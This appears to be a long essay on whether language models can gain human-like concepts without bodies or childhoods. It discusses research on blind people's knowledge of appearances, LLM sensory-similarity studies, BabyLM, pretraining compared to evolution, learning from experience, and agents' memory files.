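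The researchers measured how well judges could distinguish genuine descriptions from imitations with a statistic called d′. It is calculated by converting the rates at which a judge accepts each kind to positions on a bell curve, then subtracting the position for imitations from the position for genuine descriptions. A hypothetical judge who accepts 80% of the genuine descriptions and 30% of the imitations has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.4. A judge who accepts 80% of both has a d′ of 0, as would one who guesses. Arsal and colleagues concluded that people can acquire a group's tacit knowledge by immersion in it, which supports Collins and Evans with a stricter method, although being able to talk about an activity, such as crossing a road, is different from doing it.

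Collins and Evans admit that their boldest claim is hard to prove or disprove. The experimenter has to show that anyone who fails had every chance to learn the language, and that anyone who passes learned from language alone. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly a decade among physicists, but the rules banned mathematical questions, and he had visited the detectors.

Collins doubts that such visits taught him much physics. On a visit to Tokyo, his host told him that stray light inside a detector's tube could not be causing its unexplained noise, because shaking the tube made no difference to the output. Collins later used this argument to persuade the manager of a rival project. He cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself, but that did not matter for the argument. The result could pass easily from person to person because, unlike what red looks like, it can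 be stated in a sentence.

Collins more or less accepts this limit. He places interactional expertise between knowing a set of statements and having an experience, and he thinks it implausible that fluency would let somebody imagine giving birth as a mother can. In Lewis's terms, Collins's experts can talk like people who have had the experience but lack some of their abilities.

He has also become more cautious about applying the human results to machines. He used to agree with Lenat that Madeleine's case showed how little of a body a computer would need, but he now adds that she had a human brain, which evolved in a species with human bodies. Cats and dogs also grow up around people talking, and none has learned to converse like a human. A blind person's success therefore shows that testimony can be enough for a learner with a human brain, several other senses and people to talk to.

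### What blind people know about appearances

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* cites evidence that people born blind acquire concepts much like those of sighted people, including concepts of things that people usually learn about by sight. It presents this evidence against Aristotle's view that thinking is impossible without mental images. The two groups' concepts differ in their details, and these differences give some idea of what testimony leaves out.

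In an experiment by Andrew Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables. But *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* recounts that they did not use colour when asked to sort the same foods into groups. They knew the colours but relied on them less in their thinking, which makes sense for people who never pick out a ripe tomato by its colour.

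Judy Kim, Giulietta Elli and Marina Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested twenty people blind from birth and a group of sighted people on the size, height, shape, texture and colour of animals. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants ranked bears above cows. Most cows outweigh most bears, so seeing animals, more likely in pictures than in person, does not always help people judge their size. The two groups agreed substantially about everything except colour.

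Colour was also what sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people learned about appearances mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal is like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. This works well for texture, since a mammal probably has fur, but it does not help much in working out whether the fur is brown or grey.

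In a later study, Bedny's group found that blind and sighted people reason about colour in similar ways. Both expect, for example, two fruits of the same kind to match in colour more often than two cars. So people seem to learn principles fairly well from testimony, but arbitrary details less well, at least when nobody has much reason to mention them.

Other studies also find the largest differences for animals, which people rarely get to touch. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people's judgments of similarity differed more for pairs of birds or mammals than for pairs of places. Yet both groups, including people born blind, had distinct patterns of brain activity for living things. Sighted people in industrial societies tend to compare animals by their looks, whereas experts rely more on behaviour and habitat. Some of the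 difference may therefore reflect a habit of sighted city dwellers, and the researchers leave open whether blind and sighted ornithologists would agree more.

*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* asked people to convey words using only gestures. Blind participants produced gestures less often than sighted ones for animals and for objects that people do not handle, but just as often for objects that people do handle. For "banana", people in both groups might mime peeling one, but sighted people were more likely to then draw its shape in the air.

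All these participants had lived among the things they described, and had touched, heard and eaten many of them. Most of the gaps in their knowledge are also easy to fill. A blind person can learn that flamingos are pink by being told, but that would not enable them to recognise pink, which is the ability Lewis said Mary lacked.

### What models recover about the senses

A model trained on text alone is in some ways closer to Mary than any blind person is, because it has no senses at all. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked three OpenAI models to rate how similar pairs of colours, sounds or flavours are. The models received a code or a name for each item. Each prompt also contained three examples of human ratings, the same three for each sense, so that the model would reply with a number. The researchers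 averaged ten ratings of each pair and correlated the averages with people's ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| Judgement | Items compared | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones, from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
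| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recorded speech sounds | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The model matched people's judgements of consonants and pitch about as well as people matched each other. When the researchers split the human participants in half, the two halves' judgements correlated at only 0.46 for consonants and at 0.90 for pitch.

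The three highest correlations are for qualities that people can describe with numbers. A colour code, for example, specifies how much red, green and blue light a screen should give off. Engineers chose those three colours because of how human eyes work, so anyone who compares two codes is already using some knowledge of human vision. Part of the models' success could come from doing arithmetic on such numbers. The models did worse on the difference between an oboe and a cello, which has no such code.

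Arithmetic does not explain all of the ratings, though. People hear two notes an octave apart as more alike than notes slightly closer together, and the models' ratings had the same peak at exactly twelve semitones. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned octaves and harmonic relations. It could have learned about these from books on music theory, as Mary would have.

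Marjieh and colleagues also had people and models choose names for 330 colours from a list of fifteen. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.59 against English speakers, while English speakers in a separate laboratory study scored about 0.74. GPT-4 called 46 of the colours turquoise, while people called only 15 turquoise. In Russian, which has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, GPT-4 divided the blues roughly as Russian speakers do. It had received the same colour codes in both languages, so the difference must have come from what it had learned about how speakers of each language name colours.

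These results set a lower limit on how much a learner can recover about perception from language. The tests did not measure whether the models could recognise red, because nobody showed them anything red. Being able to recognise red would not raise a model's score on a test made of codes.

### Ratings of ordinary words

People can also rate how strongly they experience the thing a word stands for by sight, touch or taste, and how much they use their hands or feet with it. Qihui Xu and colleagues compared such ratings with models' ratings in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023). A later version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, covered ratings of about 4,400 words. Models trained on text agreed with people best on qualities not tied to the senses, such as how emotional a word is. Agreement was weaker for the senses and weakest for movements of the body.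 Models also trained on images agreed more closely with people on visual qualities.

This need not conflict with the high correlations for pitch and colour, because the questions are different. Textbooks discuss octaves at length, but few writers mention that people pick up a cup with their hand. People write less about what everyone takes for granted, as with Bender and Koller's four-legged dogs. A gap in the ratings could therefore come from what writers omit, with no further effect from the model's lack of a hand.

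GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, but in Marjieh and colleagues' study its advantage over the other models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste. The researchers attributed this advantage to richer text. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* suggests that human-like concepts may need only partial access to the senses, and that adding senses may not bring a steady improvement.

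A later paper, *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), found that larger models matched people more closely than smaller ones did, but every model differed from people more than people differed from each other. GPT-4 also matched people more closely than the newer GPT-4o did.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models, including frontier ones, on abstract concepts. It repeated two experiments in which people list the properties that a concept brings to mind. For abstract nouns, people list many sensations, feelings and social situations. The models' lists differed from people's by a large and consistent margin. Yet the researchers found features corresponding to sensory, social and internal states inside Google's open Gemma models. Perhaps the models have more of this information than their lists show, just as blind people know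 about the colours of fruit but do not sort fruit by colour.

All three comparisons take the average person as the standard, and most people can see, so blind people would not match it either. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, people who went blind early in life rated words for six senses. The paper reports that touch makes up for some of what sighted people get from vision. A difference from the average may therefore show that a learner acquired a concept in an unusual way, but other tests are needed to show that the learner cannot use the concept.

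One such test is about what people can do with an object. In 2022 Arthur Glenberg and Cameron Jones gave three language models sentences in which a man, tired of blowing on some coals, picks up either a newspaper or a rock to fan the flames. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022), in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, report that all three had trouble telling sensible uses from silly ones, and that GPT-3 did best. Glenberg thought people solve such problems by simulating the action, which a model without a body could not do. A current model also has no body, but it will choose the newspaper and explain why. Either it simulates the action in some other way, or the problem never required simulation.

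### One child's recordings

The opposite approach is to give a machine a record of one life instead of a library. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of recordings from a camera that a boy called Sam wore on his head at intervals between the ages of six months and about two years. The recordings covered roughly 1% of his waking time. The network learned from video frames and transcripts of what people said to Sam at the time. Training moved its internal code for each frame closer to its code for the accompanying words and further from its codes for other words.

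The researchers then gave it a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the recordings. It chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did less well with pictures of objects from elsewhere, but still better than chance. So a small part of one child's experience contains enough information to connect some words with things, and a fairly simple learning method can extract it. The octopus lacked this information because it had only the messages. The experiment does not show that Sam learned in the same way, since he had no transcripts and had to find the words in a stream of sound.

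The recordings also reflect Sam's own actions, because the camera moved with him when he turned his head, crawled towards things and picked them up. The psychologist Linda Smith, whose work Millhouse and colleagues summarise, attaches cameras to babies to study this. In the first three months, babies see mostly faces. Crawling babies see mainly what is on or near the floor, and toddlers see more hands, often their own, holding objects. Children were more likely to learn the name of an unfamiliar toy if it was close and in the middle of their view when a parent named it, and holding the toy also helped.

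At the same workshop, somebody asked Smith what would happen if an AI system received the data that babies collect. She answered that researchers had tried this and that it improved learning, but that such a system still cannot produce the data it needs in each new situation, as a baby does. A network trained on Sam's recordings inherits the results of his curiosity, but if it failed to learn "spoon", it could not go and fetch a spoon to learn from.

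In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein used kittens to separate the effect of receiving visual data from the effect of gathering it. They put two kittens at opposite ends of a pivoted bar inside a striped drum. One kitten walked and, by moving, carried the other around in a small basket, so both saw much the same thing. The kittens spent the rest of their time in the dark. Afterwards, the walking kitten put out its paws when lowered towards a surface, and it avoided an apparent drop. The carried kitten did neither, but it recovered within days once it could move about freely.

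The experiment with the kittens is good evidence that seeing is not enough for learning to guide one's movements by sight. It could not test whether seeing is enough for learning what things are called, but results from Vong and colleagues' network suggest that it is for some words. Unlike a machine in reinforcement learning, the network gathered none of its data by acting.

### A child's ration of text

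The BabyLM Challenge limits models to the amount of language a child encounters, without trying to reproduce any one person's life. The limit is 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. The text includes transcripts of speech to children, children's books and film subtitles.

The organisers received 31 entries in 2024. The best was a hybrid that learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Models of this size can learn a good deal of English grammar, which counts against the claim that a machine needs more text than a person could read to learn a language. But performance also rose strongly with the amount of computation, and teams could run their models over the same text many times, a kind of repetition few children get.

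The 2024 challenge also had a track in which models could learn from images as well as text, but no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. This shows that adding images to the amount of text a child encounters is not an easy way to give a model a child's abilities. It doesn't rule out that sight helps in learning language, because the teams had to find both suitable data and a way to combine images with text.

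In 2025 the organisers limited the number of passes through the text and added a track in which a model could learn by interacting with a teacher, usually another model. This brings the challenge closer to the social contact that Collins thinks language models lack. However, a teacher trained on much more text may pass on some of what it learned, so the pupil would inherit more than its own 100 million words.

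### A record that stops at a date

Marjieh and colleagues open their study by imagining an expedition to a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only an enormous archive of text. Some researchers are doing something similar with the human past by training models only on text from before a certain year. One example is Ranke-4B, a family of models from a project involving the economist Hans-Joachim Voth of the University of Zurich. The earliest of them was trained on text up to 1913.

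An ordinary language model can imitate a writer from 1913, but its training text includes accounts of the war that began the following year. A model whose training text stops in 1913 has nothing later to draw on, provided the researchers have kept out misdated books and modern introductions. It can therefore show which expectations and assumptions a reader could pick up from what people of the time wrote. It will reveal much less about people who wrote little or whose papers nobody kept.

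Researchers can check such a model against letters and newspapers held back from its training. They cannot easily run an imitation game with it, because the judge would have to be someone who was an adult in 1913.

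## Whether an inherited history counts as growing up

A model trained only on text from before 1914 did not live through that period, and neither did a woman born in 1990. She may still speak a language that people spoke then, count with numerals that came to Europe from India through the Arab world, and flinch at a snake because of something that happened to her remote ancestors. Nobody thinks less of her abilities because they draw on other people's experience, and it seems unfair to discount a machine's abilities for that reason.

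### The parity argument

In numbered form, the argument for treating the two alike is:

1. No person lives through the evolution or the cultural history that formed them.
2. Both are still part of how the person came to have their abilities, because the results arrive through genes and teaching.
3. Results of the same history reach a trained model through its design and its training data.
4. If the same results arrive and do the same work, the channel does not matter.
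5. So human history is part of how the model came to have its abilities, just as it is for a person.

The condition in line 4 keeps the argument from covering an encyclopedia, which contains many results of human history but cannot use them. The condition also makes line 4 consistent with the verdict on the granddaughter whose surgeon gave her a baker's skill.

The conclusion is probably true, but it is too weak to support the inheritance reply. The sceptics object that computers do not grow up, not that they have no ancestors. A newborn girl already has all her evolutionary inheritance, and several thousand years of culture are available to her through relatives, schools and libraries. She still has to grow up, because that is how she acquires the culture.

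Whatever corresponds to growing up in a model must happen during its training. If pretraining resembles a person's learning, the model has already had a kind of childhood spent reading, but if it resembles evolution, the model is like a newborn when pretraining ends.

### Pretraining as a crude evolution

*Animals vs Ghosts*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), compares pretraining to evolution. It responds to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who had argued on a podcast that machines should learn from experience, as animals do, without first imitating a mass of human text. Karpathy's counterexample is a baby zebra, which can run after its mother within about an hour of birth. It would not get far if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random and waiting for a reward, but evolution gave it a starting point. Developers will not rerun evolution, but they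 have a great many documents, and training on them brings a network to a point where reinforcement learning can begin to work. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", and he calls the resulting networks ghosts because they are imperfect copies of people, made from people's documents.

In OpenAI's early years, Karpathy tried doing without this stage when he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that starts from nothing and presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, and the agents are much more competent. This is decent evidence that, in practice, some inheritance has to come first, at least where rewards are rare.

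The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, raised two objections to the comparison. The first, which Zador also makes, is that a genome is far too small to contain a setting for every connection in a brain. A finished model is a list of such settings, which normally takes up about 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. The second is that evolution gives an animal a way of finding things out, whereas pretraining gives a model a great deal of what people have already found out.

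Karpathy agreed about the size. He replied to the other objection that pretraining does two separate things. The network picks up knowledge, and it also forms general procedures, such as continuing a pattern after seeing a few examples. He would like to keep the procedures and remove some of the knowledge, because he suspects that models rely on it too much. His view gives the inheritance reply only limited support, because the procedures are the part of pretraining that most resembles evolution, but they depend least on anything in particular that people wrote.

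Evolution and pretraining also reward different things. A zebra that misjudges a lion dies, whatever other zebras believe. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting what somebody wrote, so if most writers are wrong about lions, the network does best by predicting their mistake. Karpathy himself agrees with Sutton that animals hardly ever learn by having someone correct their output towards a given answer. Even a parent who guides a child's hand with a spoon is probably doing something closer to demonstrating. Evolution also left the zebra wanting milk and company, and a network does not acquire such wants by predicting text by people who have them.

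Pope rejects the comparison for another reason in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but what they learned is lost when they die. In training, however, each correction stays in the network unless a later one undoes it. In this respect, pretraining is more like one animal's learning than the history of a species.

Pretraining comes first, as evolution does, but it works more like learning, and most of what it teaches is culture. People learn in a different order. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* that babies first learn how things and people behave by dealing with them, and attach language to that knowledge later. Developers of robots often start with a language model and add sight and movement to it. For example, a child is likely to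 have broken a cup before learning the word "fragile", but a robot built this way is not.

Pezzulo and colleagues think that animals start with some structure already in place. The brain cells that help an animal keep track of where it is can show organised activity before it has explored anywhere, and moving about then brings that activity into line with the surroundings. A network that is pretrained and then acts goes through a similar sequence, except that its initial structure comes from sentences. A direct test of whether the order matters to the finished mind would train two otherwise similar machines, one on sentences before it acts and the other through action before it learns from sentences.

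### Taking part

A model in pretraining may read ten thousand stories about children learning to keep promises without taking part in any of them. Suppose, by contrast, that a seven-year-old girl promises to feed a neighbour's cat and forgets. The neighbour tells her that the cat damaged the sofa, and her father makes her apologise. Nobody asks her to look after the cat again that summer, which upsets her. The next year, she and the neighbour's son agree that a promise only counts if both people have shaken hands on it. People have corrected her and held her to her word, she has lost something she wanted, and she has helped to change the practice of promising.

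The argument from participation combines two claims about such dealings. The constitutive claim is that having them is part of belonging to a community. The causal claim is that some abilities come only from having them.

The constitutive claim is plausible for membership, but a machine falls further short of some of its conditions than others. Correction is the easiest to find, since pretraining consists almost entirely of it. But those corrections come from text finished long ago, whose writer cannot notice what the model has misunderstood. Post-training comes closer, because people judge the model's own answers. Holding a machine to its word is harder. The neighbour has to be able to find the girl who made the promise, but a chatbot that offers to look into something by Tuesday may have no record of the offer on Tuesday. Training also makes low-scoring behaviour less likely, but that is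 far from having something at stake, such as caring what happens to the cat.

Something can change a practice without being a practitioner, as a flood can change how people farm. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, discovered new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. AlphaZero had no information about clubs, tournaments or good manners at the board.

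*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) develops something like the causal claim. A system that learns from a fixed dataset can learn only the relationships in it. It can get new data by acting, but in a small world that never changes, it soon repeats whatever works and learns nothing more. Other agents keep the world changing. When an opponent finds a defence, the old attack stops working and the system has something new to learn, which is why self-play is so effective. Relationships add further pressures, because an agent that others recognise can return a favour or get caught cheating. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think such pressures helped produce the human culture that today's models learn from. They also say that existing systems with many agents still failed to produce inventions that build on each other indefinitely.

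In *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), Oudeyer links what is distinctive about human intelligence to cultural change. He says that an ant's problems stay much the same from one generation to the next, while people live among others whose customs, tools and games keep changing. A child therefore has to be good at learning rules that did not exist when her parents were young.

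This argument explains why a society might be necessary for discovering new things, but it does not show that a learner must belong to that society from the beginning. A learner can inherit what a culture has already worked out and join in afterwards. If anything, the argument supports giving a machine others to interact with after it has been trained on text.

### Like print, or like a person

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that it is a mistake to treat a large model as an intelligent agent that could have been educated well or badly. They class it with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Ideas always pass from one mind to another through something external, such as speech or a diagram. Cosma Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the article, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass between minds.

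The comparison with markets is the most informative. The price of tin sums up what thousands of miners, smelters and manufacturers know about their own affairs. It leaves out nearly all the detail, but buyers can act on it without knowing the rest. A model similarly makes an enormous body of writing usable by summarising it and losing much of it. On this account, someone who asks a model for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people who rated the model's answers.

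Farrell and colleagues contrast this with how people and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, form a model of it and revise that model when evidence contradicts it. Animals also set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues think large models do none of this, and that the models make things up because they have no conception of truth. They accept that an artificial system could one day have these abilities, since brains do, but they do not expect larger versions of current designs to have them. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi repeated that regarding large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error.

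The comparison with a price describes pretraining well, and also what most people use chatbots for. But something that passes on a culture can also grow up, as a village schoolteacher did. A model's resemblance to a price doesn't show that it is only a technology. For that, one has to show that it lacks the listed abilities. An agent that finds a software fault by experiment has revised its view of a small part of the world in response to evidence, although its goal came from whoever wanted the software fixed.

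### The compass and the teapot

Gopnik had earlier tested the difference between passing on old ideas and having new ones. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2024), Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik describe a task in which somebody has to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. A ruler is associated with a compass because people keep and mention the two together, but it is no use for drawing a circle. The teapot has a round base to trace.

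When Yiu and her colleagues asked which object goes best with the usual tool, children aged three to seven chose the associated one about 88% of the time, adults about 85% and GPT-4 about 83%. When asked which object would do the job, the children chose the useful one about 85% of the time, adults about 96% and GPT-4 about 76%. The other models tested did worse than GPT-4. The researchers concluded that the models were good at imitating and weaker at innovating.

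However, a system that knew only which words occur together should have chosen the ruler nearly every time. GPT-4 chose the teapot in about three cases out of four, which was closer to the children's results than to those expected of such a system. The children and the models differed in degree, and developers have since replaced those models. A current model will pick the teapot and explain how to hold it steady, though it may have read about the experiment. The task is also a fairly easy test of innovation, because the useful object is on the table and the experimenter has set the problem.

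New results are better evidence. In 2025 DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a computer program, another program scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Among other things, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Strassen's 1969 method requires. No text contained that procedure for the models to copy, and people have since obtained other new results from models.

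Defenders of the technology view can reply that the innovation belongs to the people and models together. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring program, and the models supplied variations, most of them useless, until one scored well. That is a fair description, but human invention often works in much the same way. Edison's staff tried a great many materials for the filament of a light bulb, and we do not say that they were merely passing on existing knowledge. The reply is stronger if innovation includes recognizing that a problem is worth working on, since AlphaEvolve provides no evidence about whether models can do that. Still, AlphaEvolve improved on a mathematical procedure, which no library catalogue has done, so the claim that large models can only pass on and rearrange what people know needs weakening.

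### Learning from one's own experience

Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton agree with much of what Gopnik says about imitation, but they expect machines to move beyond it. They argue that the human data that could improve a strong model is running out, and that human data cannot contain discoveries people have not made, so the next source must be data that a system generates by acting. They want the system to learn from one long stream of experience instead of separate short conversations, to act through more than text, and to plan and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought.

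Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from consequences. When an assistant suggests a cake recipe in ordinary post-training, an expert may read it and say whether it looks good. This limits the model, which cannot discover a better recipe if the expert wrongly thinks it would taste awful. Silver and Sutton would instead have someone bake the cake, eat it and report whether it was nice.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that wrote mathematical proofs a program could check and was the first to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 proofs that people had written over many years. It then generated 100 million more, about a thousand for each one it received, through trial and error, with the program checking its attempts.

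Silver and Sutton see inheritance as a danger as well as a limit. A model that learned to reason from the thoughts of people 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, and one that learned from people 1,000 years ago might explain it by God. People got beyond these ideas by testing them against the world. Silver and Sutton say a system that cannot do this becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues make a similar point about the experiment in which particles passing through two slits form a wave-like pattern. An algorithm that knew everything people knew beforehand could not have predicted the result. Physicists could not predict it either, so they had to do the experiment.

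Sutton has gone further elsewhere. According to Karpathy, he told Patel that he favours something like Turing's child machine, which would never stop learning and would have no stage of imitating web pages. He thinks that pretraining contaminates the result with human bias even when it is only a starting point for reinforcement learning. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* describes him showing a video of a baby crawling and examining toys, as an example of what language models cannot do. He uses "experience" to mean simply the data one gets from interacting with the world.

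This makes Sutton's position in the dispute over premise 1 unusual. Like the sceptics, he thinks a mind has to learn from its own dealings with the world, but he sees no reason why a machine can't have such dealings. His view gives almost no support to the inheritance reply.

But AlphaProof combines both approaches. People supplied the first proofs, the formal language and the program that decides whether a proof is correct. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but Karpathy replies that Go is a simple, closed world and, for the algorithm, a harder version of noughts and crosses. A system can check a hundred million proofs because checking is quick, but baking a cake takes too long to repeat that many times, and Silver and Sutton themselves note that a drug trial can't be hurried. The more a field depends on slow events in the world, the more a new learner gains by starting from what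 other people have already tried.

A system that only reads risks ending up in an echo chamber, even though its reading exposes it to more than one opinion. The human record contains both animism and the arguments against it, along with instructions for finding out who is right. A model can inherit the idea of an experiment, but it then needs some way to carry one out.

### What an agent keeps

The systems of 2026 do have ways of learning from what they do. These differ mainly in how long the effects last.

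Reinforcement learning changes the parameters, so its effects persist when customers use the model. It is the clearest case of lived experience that a model has, though an odd one. Many copies attempt many tasks at once, and their results all go into one set of parameters. If the model deletes the wrong file, the exercise starts again with the file restored. The model comes away with skills but no memory of any particular attempt.

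An agent can also learn during a long run of work after training, but this learning is held in its context, the text it is currently processing, rather than in its parameters. For example, an agent that spends hours on a piece of software may discover that a test fails only when the computer's clock is set to another time zone, and it can use this for the rest of the run. Astra's program for predicting the patrols in an ARC-AGI-3 maze is another example.

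A calculation by Patel illustrates the difference. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its parameters have room for only about 0.07 bits per token. For each token of the current conversation, it stores about 320 kilobytes of working data, some 35 million times as much. This ratio exaggerates how much the model learns from the conversation, because a token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry at most 17 bits, and the rest of the stored data comes from the model's own processing. Still, the calculation fits Karpathy's description of what is in the parameters as a hazy recollection and what is in the context as working memory.

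When a run ends, an agent loses its context unless something saves it. Agents therefore write notes in files that they read at the start of the next session. Karpathy regards such files as a way of learning through text instead of parameters. They work well for facts, such as a time zone, but less well for the feel of a codebase, which, like baking, is learned partly through practice.

Like the granddaughter, an agent reading its own notes has to make what it can of the words of someone who was there. It learns about its own past the same way it learns about anyone else's, so the line between inheritance and lived experience is harder to draw for agents than for people. Yesterday's work changed the system only if "the system" includes the files as well as the parameters. In that case, the system has something of a continuing life.

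Agents still lack a dependable way of turning daily work into lasting skill. In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that one could not just tell an agent something and expect it to remember. In July 2026, Pezzulo and colleagues still listed continual learning among the significant challenges for AI systems that act in the physical world. This is difficult partly because new training tends to damage old learning, as it did in the model that had learned compassion for animals. Developers also have reasons to keep a model fixed. They can test one set of parameters before releasing it, but they could hardly test a million versions, each changing in a different office. Where customers allow it, developers can use records of a model's work to train its successor, which preserves the learning in a different model.

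### Growing up, belonging and acting

A system can inherit the results of other people's childhoods, but it cannot inherit having grown up, just as no one can inherit being a veteran. A trained model doesn't need to inherit a developmental history, however, because its training is one. Reinforcement learning is the only part of that training that depends much on what the model does, so the model has grown up through its own activity only in a limited sense. Its development also mostly stops when people begin to use it, at about the point where a new employee would start to learn the job. Anyone who thinks, as Collins does, that the early years must include something like a family will say that the most important stage is still missing.

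Belonging to a culture involves both knowing it and being a member of it. A model knows a great deal about how people marry, apologise and queue, nearly all of it inherited. This knowledge goes out of date because the culture changes while the parameters stay fixed, although a model can look things up. A model largely lacks membership, which depends on other people correcting the newcomer, relying on it and holding it to what it said. To do that, they need to deal with the same individual from one week to the next. Memory files help a little. But the physicists who ignored a stranger's well-produced paper were relying on years of talk among people they knew, and even a model with a good memory could join that conversation only if they let it in.

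Fjelland's complaint that computers cannot intervene in the world no longer holds for agents, which intervene whenever they change a program to see what happens. Many also affect things outside the computer by sending messages and placing orders. But most have little contact with physical objects, and none has the needs that Dreyfus thought gave people their sense of what matters. How serious this is depends on the work. Oudeyer similarly says that whether intelligence needs a body depends on the problems an organism has to solve in its surroundings. A system that deals only with tenancy law can probably manage without experience of handling objects, while one that looks after small children will need to know a lot about how objects behave.
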